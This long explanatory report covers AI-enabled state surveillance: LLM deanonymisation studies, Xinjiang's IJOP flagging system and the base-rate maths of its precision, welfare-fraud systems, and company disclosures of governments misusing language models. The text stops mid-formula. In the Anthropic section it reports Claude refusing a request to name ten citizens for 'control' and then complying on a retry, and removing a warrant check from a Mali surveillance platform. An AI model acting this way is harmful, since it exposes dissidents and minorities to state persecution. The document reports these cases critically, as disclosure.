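### Finding the person behind an anonymous account

People who write online under a pseudonym often reveal their profession, home town and hobbies over several years of posts. Investigators could always combine such details to identify the writer, but the work took hours, so they reserved it for important targets. With language models, it now takes little time or effort.

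Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave a summary of each person's posts to a language model that could search the web. The model could name someone or abstain. The researchers measured recall, the share of all the users whom the model correctly identified, and precision, the share of its identifications that were right.

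The model correctly identified 226 people, a recall of 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right, and it abstained in most of the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a government could try 100,000 accounts for between $100,000 and $400,000. Including failed attempts, each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6.

Results varied with the material:

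| Whom the model tried to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users | 67% | 90% |
| Two groups of users of the forum site Reddit | 25–52% | 72–90% |
| 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews | 27% | 82% |

The interviews are the most realistic test, because the scientists' names really were hidden. They came from 125 conversations about using AI in research published by the AI company Anthropic. The model named 11 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, an earlier study of the same interviews, Li (2026) traced six of 24 to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of those publications were single-author theses, which identified the scientist outright.

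Lermen and colleagues also built a system that matches profiles across two large collections without searching the web. It finds similar profiles, then has a language model compare the best candidates. The system linked 45.1 per cent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles when set so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct. An older statistical method linked 0.1 per cent and similarity search alone linked 4.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from having the model reason about the candidates. At the same precision, the system matched only 2.8 per cent of Reddit users across different film communities.

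The study shows that ordinary users who reveal a lot about themselves can no longer rely on the effort needed to investigate them for protection. It does not show that a government could unmask two-thirds of all anonymous accounts, because people who link a forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that these profiles were easier to identify than most. For ethical reasons, they did not try to unmask any genuinely pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit users.

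The 90 per cent precision may not carry over either, because everyone in the Hacker News test had a public profile to find. Suppose an investigator tries 1,000 accounts, and only 100 of their owners have such a profile. At the study's recall, the model would correctly name 67 of those owners. If it also guessed wrongly for 7.4 per cent of all the accounts, as it did in the test, it would produce 74 wrong names, and precision would fall below half. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often on ordinary profiles than on theirs, but precision falls in this example even though the rate of wrong guesses stays the same.

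The Chinese police have less need to use language models to identify who runs an account on a domestic platform, because the company can look up the registered phone number. These models are most useful where a government cannot order a company to hand over a name, such as on foreign platforms, where many exiles and other critics write.

### China's new digital identity

In November 2026, eleven Chinese government and Party bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), issued rules on "distributed digital identity" that take effect on 1 March 2027. Under the full text published by Xinhua, a person can apply for an identity that works across different services. Each identity has a permanent identifier and a private key, a secret code that proves control of the identity. A state-planned blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, supports the system.

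The police verify individuals, partly through the national internet identity service that China introduced in 2025. The authorities that manage unified social credit codes verify companies. The rules encourage agencies and companies to connect the new identity to the digital yuan, tax services, transport tickets, customs and website log-ins, and to use it to identify AI agents.

The rules also include privacy protections. Use is voluntary, and a person can disclose only part of a credential, which might let them prove their age without giving a name. Service providers may collect only necessary data and may not use verification records for profiling or marketing. They may link the identifier to a user's other accounts only when necessary and with consent.

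Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026), a statement by a network of activists, argues that the state still keeps control at every stage. An operator authorised by the Cyberspace Administration runs the blockchain, every participant must use the authorised service, and the rules set up no independent oversight. The group expects officials to find it much easier to match people's spending with their travel and online activity.

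The text supports much of this criticism. The rules ban unnecessary linking by the companies and institutions that provide identity services, but contain no equivalent ban for the police. As a result, shops and websites will probably learn less about their users, while the state gets a common key to more of their records. How much this adds to the state's ability to connect records depends on how many people sign up and whether services stay usable for those who don't. Identity numbers and registered phones already connect many records, so the change may be smaller than the activists fear, at least inside China.

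### Hong Kong's AI City Brain

In September 2026 Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, announced an "AI City Brain" that would combine data from government departments and use AI to predict risks. The working group in charge first met on 4 December, according to the government's *AI城市大腦系統工作組首次開會* (2026) ("AI City Brain working group holds first meeting"). The group aims to have the main screens for extreme weather ready before the 2027 typhoon season.

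Departments run separate systems for typhoons, landslides, floods and blocked roads. The first stage of the AI City Brain will connect some of these, including the AI systems that warn of landslides and monitor flooding. It will cost about HK$200 million and should be finished in early 2028. The official account, *AI城市大腦首階段料2028年完成* (2026) ("First stage of AI City Brain expected in 2028"), says the whole system will need six to nine years to mature, based on experience in Shanghai and Hangzhou.

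Eric Chan, Hong Kong's chief secretary, said the AI City Brain is a tool for managing the city and not for monitoring individual citizens (趙, 2026, *陳國基：香港將成立工作組 研究建設“AI城市大腦”*, "Hong Kong to set up working group on AI City Brain"). Chris Tang, the security secretary, added that staff must check every suggestion the AI makes (陳, 2026, *「AI城市大腦」系統建議須經人手驗證*, "AI City Brain's suggestions must have human verification").

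The landslide and flood systems fit this description because they identify nobody. But Lee also listed everyday public order among the first-stage uses, according to *建設AI城市大腦提升治理* (2026) ("Building an AI City Brain to improve governance"), and the government plans to expand the system later to all city management and security. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) points out that the proposal includes a police-led platform for major incidents, and that the limits on access, data retention and oversight are unclear.

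Chan's denial describes what the government intends now, and a later government could intend something else. A legal or technical barrier between the City Brain and the SmartView cameras would be better evidence, as would a rule requiring departments to remove personal details before they share data. Without such limits, the system could later be used to track people, even if nobody is designing it for that purpose now.

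### Where the links break

Many failures occur because agencies store records in different formats, guard their own data, or never send it. A better AI model does not fix this, because it cannot analyse records it does not receive. At the time of the MERICS study, most entries on various sector blacklists did not effectively reach China's central databases. Even Hong Kong, with a single city government and ample money, expects to spend years connecting its departments.

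An exact link can also lead to the wrong person. A phone number identifies the subscriber, who may have given the phone to a parent or lent it to a friend. A travel card identifies its registered holder, even when someone else is using it. The new digital identity has the same weakness, since anyone who has a user's private key can use it. The rules make users responsible for keeping their keys safe.

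Bad records cause further errors, even in carefully managed collections. NIST removed images from its own test sets of police photographs because some showed faces in profile, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts or pictures on a wall behind the subject. Removing them reduced the measured miss rate of every algorithm. If a police force enrolled such an image, it could end up searching for a wanted man using the face on his T-shirt instead of his own.

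Each step in linking a record to a person adds a chance of error. Suppose an investigator links a post to an account, the account to a phone and the phone to the person who was using it, and each link is right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three links are right in only about 86 per cent of cases.

Joining databases can reduce such errors when the records are independent. If a face match places a woman at a station and her phone was there at the same minute, the match is much more likely to be right. If her phone was in another city, an officer has reason to doubt the match. But a second database provides no check if its entry was copied from the first. A clerk's typing error in an identity number will then appear in both, and the agreement will make the wrong person look like a certain match.

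## How systems flag suspects, and how often they are wrong

Once police can connect records to named people, they have to decide whom to investigate. Software can apply a fixed rule to everyone's records, or it can estimate from past cases who is likely to cause trouble. Both methods flag innocent people. If the people the police want are rare, most flags can be wrong even when the software classifies almost everyone correctly.

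The best-documented system of this kind is IJOP, the police platform in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Much of what outsiders know about its rules comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The group obtained the phone app that connects officials to the platform, then hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to help examine its code and recreate its screens.

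### What IJOP collects

IJOP receives data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that pick up the identifiers of nearby phones and computers. It also appears to draw on records of parcel deliveries and electricity use. Drivers in Xinjiang have to swipe their identity cards to buy petrol, which lets the system compare the buyer with the registered owner of the car.

Officials collect much of the remaining data by hand. They question people at home, in the street and inside "political education" camps, then fill in a form on the app with fields for height, blood type, religion, political status, vehicles, bank accounts and relatives. The platform links the answers to the person's identity number. Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, although the people detained as a result have mainly been Turkic Muslims.

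### The rules for suspicion

The app lists 36 "person types" for special attention. Many have no obvious connection with violence:

| Subject | Examples from the 36 types |
|---|---|
| Religion | Unofficial imams; people who went on the hajj without permission; people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Past punishment | Former camp inmates; people who served sentences for the 2009 Urumqi riots, and their families |
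| Daily habits | People who have given up smartphones; people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door |
| Movement | People who have returned from abroad, moved house or registered to travel abroad |
| Household | Abnormal electricity use; more children than the law allows |
| Identity | People whose phone, car or identity card does not match their own details |
| Relationships | People linked to someone abroad, on the run or under special watch |

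One type covers households whose electricity meter number is missing from the data officials collected on a home visit. An official's omission could therefore make a family look suspicious.

The app also lists 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Skype, Apple's iMessage and virtual private networks, which people use to get around internet censorship. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He explained that it came installed on phones sold in the foreign country where he lived, and she sent him the receipt to prove he had bought his there. The authorities took him to a camp soon afterwards.

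The electricity rule shows how a flag is meant to work. An officer receives an alert with the dates of unusual consumption and the meter reading, and must find out why. The app offers a menu of explanations, including new appliances, renovation, farming and tools with no reasonable domestic use. The officer picks one and decides whether the police should investigate further.

A similar rule covers phones, identity cards and vehicles that have gone "off-grid", meaning that the system can no longer track them. The officer might report that a car is under repair or that its owner has sold it. For an identity card, the possible explanations include that its owner is in criminal detention or political education. IJOP evidently did not always have a record of people held by other parts of the state.

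### The tasks sent to officers

The app labels these assignments "investigative missions". The central system sends an officer a name and a reason for concern. The officer questions the person or their relatives, sometimes searches a phone, and reports back on whether the person seems suspicious. At checkpoints, the system can also send officers instructions to collect information from someone, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately.

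The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), an investigation based on a leaked police database from Urumqi, the regional capital, describes a case in which IJOP ordered police to investigate a group on the messaging app WeChat. The group had offered free travel to a relative of a supposed extremist. Police picked up one Uyghur man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. The officers wrote that they did not suspect him, but they still confiscated his phone, had the community monitor his household and entered a record about him into the system. Their notes suggest that the real reason was his eldest sister's religious activity five months earlier.

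The flag was wrong, but it left him with a police record that could make another flag more likely. A former detainee described a similar problem to Human Rights Watch. A week after the police released him as innocent, he set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping centre. Officers advised him to avoid public places.

### What the researchers could not see

Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and did not connect to IJOP's servers. It saw forms, menus and instructions but no live data, and could not examine the central system's calculations. It therefore could not tell how much electricity use counted as abnormal, or how the system detected that someone was using another person's phone and selected targets for a crackdown on phone content.

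Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018) is similarly cautious. The company rated only four of its 24 findings as clear human rights violations, including the collection of blood types and political views. It rated most of the others "assumed", because it had found signs of a violation but did not know the wider context.

Most of the known rules are simple filters. If the driver buying petrol is not the car's owner, for example, the system sends someone to ask why. Human Rights Watch did not know how far the central system also used more complex analysis. James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor, was more certain. He told ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, that IJOP was a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgement.

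The available evidence does not support such a strong claim. A leaked 2017 instruction told officials to treat people more severely if they had several suspicious labels, and to consider how harmful each label was. A computer can do that by adding up points, as Meritown did. The Intercept's files show police using face recognition, which is AI, and the anthropologist Darren Byler saw signs in them that machine learning was spreading. But the documented reasons for suspicion are mostly ones officials could have written down themselves.

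Evidence about IJOP since 2019 is thinner. Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) reported that officials had begun using its data to screen applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China. According to a procurement document from January 2020, the state-owned company behind IJOP had built a similar system in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for about $43 million.

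The Washington research organisation C4ADS (2026) found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025 about data centres. The region was evidently still investing in the infrastructure that surveillance needs, but this does not show whether IJOP still follows the rules in the 2017 version of the app.

### One week in June 2017

In 2019 ICIJ published the China Cables, a set of leaked documents about the camps and IJOP. They include the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), which the Party's security command in Xinjiang sent to local leaders. It gives the results of flags in the region's four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June:

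| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Placed under preventive watch | 2,096 | 9% |
| Not located or otherwise not yet detained | 5,508 | 23% |
| Unexplained | 419 | 2% |
| All people flagged | 24,412 | 100% |

"Education and training" meant internment in a camp, so officials interned or criminally detained 16,389 people, 67 per cent of those flagged. If they found none of the 5,508, they had located 18,904 people and locked up 87 per cent of them.

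The second figure is less certain. The command described the 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". Many had moved away or could not be identified. The list also included dead people whose documents others were still using. But the command also complained that public officials and university students were "difficult to handle", so officers had probably found some of the people in this group. If so, the share of located people who were locked up was below 87 per cent.

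Results also differed greatly between prefectures. Officials in Hotan interned or detained 92 per cent of the people flagged there, compared with about a third in Kizilsu. These shares are approximate, because the prefecture totals in the English translation add up to 200 more than the overall total. The people flagged in the two places may have differed, but a gap this large suggests that much depended on local officials.

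### Why the detention rate does not measure accuracy

In Xinjiang the flag was itself a reason for detention, so these figures do not show that IJOP was right 67 or 87 per cent of the time. Measuring precision, the share of flags that are right, requires finding out the truth independently of the flag. Officials who trusted the system completely would have detained every flagged person they could find, and even a useless system would then have looked perfect by this measure.

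The Aksu list, a leaked spreadsheet from late 2018, shows what officials accepted as grounds for detention. It names more than 2,000 people in part of Aksu prefecture whom IJOP had apparently flagged and officials had sent to camps. Among other checks, Human Rights Watch found that Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the list and that a foreign phone number in it belonged to a detainee's sister. The detainee was accused of having "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from that sister.

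The reasons given for listing other people were that they had studied the Quran, repeatedly switched off their phones, travelled to another city without telling officials, were generally untrustworthy, or were born after 1980. For one man, the reason given was that suspicion of him could not be eliminated.

Only about 10 per cent of the detainees, just over 200 people, were there for "terrorism" or "extremism", and the authorities accused none of them of committing or planning violence. By the authorities' own account, about one in five of this group, or about 2 per cent of everyone on the list, had downloaded or shared forbidden content. The rest were related to someone who had done so or whom the police had detained on such grounds.

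An official who worked with IJOP told Human Rights Watch that every area had an arrest quota, and that officials met it by picking up drunks, people who quarrelled with their neighbours and people they considered lazy, then accusing them of extremism. This is one person's account, but it is another reason not to treat detention as proof, and it would help to explain why so many flags led to a camp.

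The Chinese government rejects the whole account. Its embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news" in a statement that ICIJ published. It said Xinjiang had no detention camps, only centres that taught Mandarin, law and job skills to prevent terrorism, and that trainees' personal freedom was fully guaranteed. It added that the region had not had a terrorist incident in three years.

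The documents are probably genuine. ICIJ had linguists and specialists on Xinjiang examine them, and former detainees corroborated their contents. The embassy's claim about terrorism, even if true, doesn't measure precision, because a government that detains enough people may well lock up a few who would have carried out attacks, along with a very large number who would not.

### How to calculate precision

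Precision depends on the base rate, b, the false positive rate, f, and the detection rate, d, which is the share of real targets whom the system flags. In a population of N people, the system produces

N × b × d true flags, and

N × (1 − b) × f false flags.

Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags. N cancels out, which leaves

precision = bd ÷ [bd + (1 − b)f]

Suppose a state screens 13 million people, the number of Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, and 1 in 10,000 is a real target. There are then 1,300 targets and 12,998,700 other people. A system that detects 99 per cent of the targets gives these results:

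| False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,287 | 129,987 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,287 | 12,999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,287 | 1,300 | 50% |

In the first row, the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of targets and 99 per cent of everyone else, yet about 99 per cent of its flags are wrong. A better detection rate would hardly help, since finding every target would add only 13 true flags. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to fall to roughly the base rate.

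The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and a higher one would raise precision. In 2019 the Chinese government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. If they were all terrorists from this population, the base rate would be about 1 in 1,000. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, precision would still be only 9 per cent.

Repeated screening makes the problem of false positives worse. If the system checks everyone once a month and its errors are independent, a false positive rate of 1 per cent per check means that about 11 per cent of innocent people are flagged at least once a year. In practice, errors tend to fall on the same people repeatedly, because the traits that trigger them, such as having a sister abroad, often persist from month to month.

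The usual answer is that a flag only starts an investigation. This can work, but only if officers look for new evidence, because repeating the system's output adds nothing. If officers investigated all 131,000 people in the first row, and cleared 99 per cent of the innocent without clearing any real targets, half of the remaining suspects would be real targets. At an hour per case, this would take about 70 officers a full year.

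### Base rates in the police's own data

Leaked documents from Xinjiang provide real numbers for similar estimates. One bulletin in The Irish Times' *China Cables* concerns Zapya, an app for sharing files without an internet connection. The authorities counted 1,869,100 Uyghur users in about a year and said 32 of them had joined terrorist organisations. Even if all 32 cases were genuine, that is about one user in 58,000. A system with a 99 per cent detection rate and a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, matching the best in the table, would flag about 187 innocent users along with the 32. IJOP officials nevertheless treated use of the app as suspicious in itself, and the Aksu list includes it among the reasons for detention.

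Police searches of phones in Urumqi rarely found forbidden files. The police made residents install an app that checked the files on their phones against a list of about 50,000 forbidden ones, using each file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that over nine months in 2017 and 2018 the app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times. The app found forbidden files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly 1 in 860.

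About 4 per cent of those phones had files calling for violence, which is some 56 of the 1.2 million phones searched. The true number could be higher, because nearly half of the flagged phones contained files that Human Rights Watch could not identify. About 42 per cent had violent or gruesome material, which can include footage of killings by drug gangs. Of the distinct files that the app matched, 57 per cent were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

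The software probably made almost no mistakes here. Two different files very rarely have the same fingerprint by accident, so a phone that the app flagged for a Quran reading almost certainly contained that reading. The error came from whoever put the reading on a list of "violent and terrorist" files, so more accurate software would have found the same recordings.

Whether such a flag counts as false therefore depends on the trait the police were looking for. Precision was extremely low for finding people who were planning attacks, but much higher for finding people who kept religious recordings without the state's approval. Human Rights Watch concluded from IJOP's rules that finding real terrorists was not one of the system's central goals.

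Police elsewhere in Urumqi also searched many people with little result. In one week in April 2018, officers in a neighbourhood of about 30,000 people checked 2,057 phones and 935 faces and reported no suspects.

### Two systems whose errors came to light

Nobody has independently reviewed IJOP's flags, but two welfare systems in democracies show what such a review can find. The state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 to manage unemployment benefits and detect fraud. After complaints and lawsuits, the state's unemployment agency re-examined nearly two years of fraud findings:

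| Who made the finding | Findings | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

In all, the system wrongly accused people in about 44,000 cases. They usually had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

One cause was that MiDAS could take the wages an employer reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could appear to have earned money while unemployed. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within about ten days, it could treat that as fraud. The agency had cut about a third of its staff when it introduced the system, which left fewer people to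 notice the mistakes.

The Australian government made a similar error on a larger scale. Between 2016 and 2019, its Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not produce old payslips, the scheme divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

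Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. The formula spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. She now appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income, and the government demands that she repay benefits to which she was entitled.

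In 2021 an Australian federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. These figures do not give an error rate, because averaging, though unlawful, might still produce roughly the right debt for someone with a steady income. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". It blamed ministers and senior officials as well as the formula, because the government had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began.

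Both systems failed by applying a bad assumption to a very large number of people, which did not require sophisticated AI. The errors fell mainly on those with irregular work, a pattern that a single false positive rate for the whole population would have hidden. Both systems also made people prove their innocence, much as officials in Xinjiang detained people whose suspicion they could not rule out. The main difference is that people in Michigan and Australia could eventually take the government to court. Until they did, the money coming in looked like evidence that the systems worked, just as the number of detentions did in Xinjiang.

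### Does a repressive state need precision?

A government that wants to frighten people might not care if its system flags innocent people. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness of IJOP's investigations was deliberate. People are afraid partly because they never know when they are in trouble. On this view, arresting an innocent person still serves the state because it frightens the neighbours who hear about it.

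The counter-argument is that people obey in order to avoid punishment. If the state punishes them anyway, they have less reason to obey. Suppose the state punishes everyone it flags. Let S be the cost of the punishment to a person and K the cost of obeying. Someone who disobeys is punished with probability d, and someone who obeys with probability f. Obeying is worthwhile if

(d − f) × S > K

If S is 100, d is 99 per cent and f is 1 per cent, obeying is worth 98 to the person. These are the rates in the first row of the earlier table, where only 1 per cent of the flags were right, so people can still have a strong reason to obey when precision is low. When real targets are rare, nearly all of the people punished can be innocent even though each innocent person is unlikely to be punished.

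A high false positive rate weakens the incentive to obey. If the state punishes half of those who disobey and 40 per cent of those who obey, obeying lowers the risk of punishment by only 10 percentage points. Parts of Xinjiang may have come close to this. ICIJ refers to reports that police in some southern villages had orders to round up nearly 40 per cent of the adults.

People also need to know how to stay safe. One former resident told Human Rights Watch that nobody knew which apps or files the authorities considered unlawful. The Intercept found that police had detained women for studying the Quran in an online group when this was still legal. Some residents gave up their smartphones to avoid the constant checks, but anyone who does so falls under one of IJOP's 36 person types. People could also be flagged for being born after 1980, which they cannot change.

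Fear still changed how people behaved. Former residents said they had stopped discussing anything important with their families by phone. At one mosque in Urumqi, visits over four months were 96 per cent lower than a year earlier. The mosque had closed temporarily and lost its imam, but the police also reported that worshippers were in camps or afraid to practise their religion.

Arbitrary punishment can therefore work well enough for a government that wants a whole group to fall silent and stop worshipping. It works much less well if the government wants people to do something specific, such as pay a debt. The courts' judgment defaulter list would lose most of its power to make debtors pay if those who had paid were almost as likely to be on it as those who had not.

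False alarms also take up the time of staff who are supposed to find real targets. The official who described the arrest quotas said that they and their colleagues could not have finished all of IJOP's checks if they had taken them seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in his fields. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine, although a man planning an attack could have given the same answer.

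## What language models add to surveillance

Language models can now do much of the surveillance work that used to require people. IJOP could flag a man for having WhatsApp on his phone, but an officer had to read his messages to learn what he had written. Officers also had to watch footage, piece together people's lives from scattered records and decide what deserved attention, so police could monitor only a small number of people closely.

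In a court brief quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, employees of OpenAI and Google define AI-enabled mass surveillance as the ability to monitor, analyse and act on a whole population's behaviour continuously and in real time. No documented system does all of this yet, but governments already use language models for parts of it.

### How a model reads and watches

With a language model, an official can describe in ordinary words what to look for, whereas older software needed a list of keywords or many labelled examples. This is possible because developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text, then train it to follow instructions. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts them according to the surrounding tokens, so "strike" ends up with different numbers in a message about wages and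 a message about bowling.

Suppose a villager writes to a friend, "We're on the early train to the capital. Bring the land papers." A search for the word "petition" would miss this message, but a language model can infer that the two may be going to petition the government about a land dispute, because its training text contained many accounts of such trips.

Models handle images in a similar way. Software cuts a picture into small patches and converts them into numbers, which the model processes together with the words of a question. The American civil liberties group ACLU warned that an earlier technology, video analytics, could keep constant watch through large numbers of cameras. That software generally needed separate training for each thing it had to recognise, but an official can simply ask a newer model whether anyone in the picture is handing out leaflets.

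To summarise someone's life, a model needs to take in many records together. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, reads text and images and can handle a million tokens at once, according to Build Fast with AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Review*. If a person's messages and records came to 20,000 tokens a day, 50 days of them would fit. The model can then write a profile, answer questions about it or score the person on whatever scale an official describes.

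### Models as analysts

The most detailed evidence of governments doing this comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes surveillance operations that the company found among users of its model, Claude, between January and July 2026. None of these operations used Anthropic's most capable models.

In its overview, Anthropic says that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religion once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The case study, however, describes one operator running what was "likely" a religious affairs desk, with Claude doing the work of a team of analysts. It gives no earlier staff numbers and no count of investigations, so readers cannot calculate the saving in labour.

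The operator supplied material in several languages, and Claude translated and summarised it into Chinese dossiers that followed fixed templates. The targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement, and some were private citizens. Each dossier had to cover the target's activities relating to China, any scandals, and anything officials could use as leverage.

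Chinese police and security offices used Claude for similar routine work. A municipal cyber police unit used it to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so colleagues could do the same. The bureau also asked Claude for the assembly point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. A police academy student requested a report naming ten private citizens for "control", which Claude refused at first but provided when the student tried again. "Control" can mean stopping people from petitioning, summoning them for coercive questioning or closely monitoring their movements.

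Another operator used Claude to recruit informants among people with access to Uyghur military units in Syria. The operator had bulk-copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used these to profile people, including some who might be easy to recruit because they were short of money or separated from their families. It then drafted recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator spoke no Arabic, so without a model this work would have needed a fluent speaker for several days.

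Commercial vendors are also developing surveillance services that use language models. An account that Anthropic links to S2T, a surveillance company, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time from users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Claude returned each writer's likely location, demographic group and political leaning. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot, and found no evidence that the later stages of S2T's surveillance had reached real targets.

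### Models as engineers

A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude as the main programmer of Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises speakers who change SIM cards, flags people who use encryption and infers secret meetings. It can also produce a dossier on any phone number, and Claude removed the warrant requirement for this feature at the consultant's request.

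Anthropic's overview says Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers, but the case study says the consultant directed Claude to generate them. The finished platform runs local models on the client's own computers, so the most likely explanation is that Claude wrote the software and another model now writes the dossiers. Banning the consultant did not shut down the platform, because it runs locally.

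Small states could already buy interception systems from foreign companies. The Mali case was new because one person could build a system to order, without a vendor who might refuse or a team of engineers who might object or leak.

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units in Iran. One unit, based in Qom, used Claude to build a Firefox extension that posed as a guide to prayer times. A member used it to harvest the identities of social media users in bulk. The unit also built tools to unmask users of a messaging service and to find the person behind a phone number.

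The second unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. The unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 accounts belonging to members of the opposition and Iranians abroad. It also built a new interface for Arman, the case management system both units used. A person's file in Arman contains their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action".

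Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but helped with many of their requests for software. This is unsurprising, because a request to fix a database form may look like ordinary office work, unlike a request to profile a dissident.

### What the companies saw and what they inferred

Anthropic can see what users type, the files they upload and Claude's replies, so its account of the tasks is probably reliable. It has to infer who the users work for. It has high confidence that the Iranian units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies, but low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of the agency. Some figures come from the users themselves, such as the Iranian organisation's claim to have profiled 6,388 people in one year.

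The company usually cannot see what happens after a user copies the output. It does not report how many dossiers Lakana 360 has produced, or whether police questioned any of the ten people named in the academy student's report. It selected these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, so they do not show how common such use is. It also cannot see how governments use models that they run on their own computers.

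OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) suggests that state operations against critics can still need many people even when they use AI. It describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. One report claimed that 300 operators were working on these operations in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that at least hundreds of people were involved across China, although the teams used AI for monitoring, profiling and translation.

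The two companies describe different work. The operators in OpenAI's case mainly tried to influence and intimidate people. They ran thousands of fake accounts and filed false complaints to get critics banned from social media, and plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives. A language model can draft a complaint or a poster, but a person still has to put the poster up. Running fake accounts is easier to automate, so the staffing may also reflect how recently these teams had adopted AI. The reports in OpenAI's case mostly date from 2025, before the operations that Anthropic describes.

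A large staff did not guarantee results either. The user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims, but it found online activity that matched several of them, including the use of a rare hashtag.

The other monitoring tools in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) are mostly proposals. One user asked ChatGPT for promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government entity, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not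 tell whether anyone had used the systems. When other users asked who funded a critical X account and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

A later report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes users who asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would watch "key persons" online, download their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing data, but no ideas for collecting it. These cases show that people working for the Chinese state want such systems, but provide much weaker evidence than Anthropic's that the systems exist.

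Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases mostly support this, since the targets are dissidents and minorities whom these governments have long watched. But cost affects how many lower-priority people a government watches. The religious affairs operator compiled a profile of an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong, who might not have justified a week of an analyst's time. Klein also said that some users switch to open models, which anyone can download and run, when Anthropic's safeguards hinder them.

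### What mass reading costs

A simple formula gives the annual cost of having a model read a population's messages and records:

annual cost = N × T × P × 365

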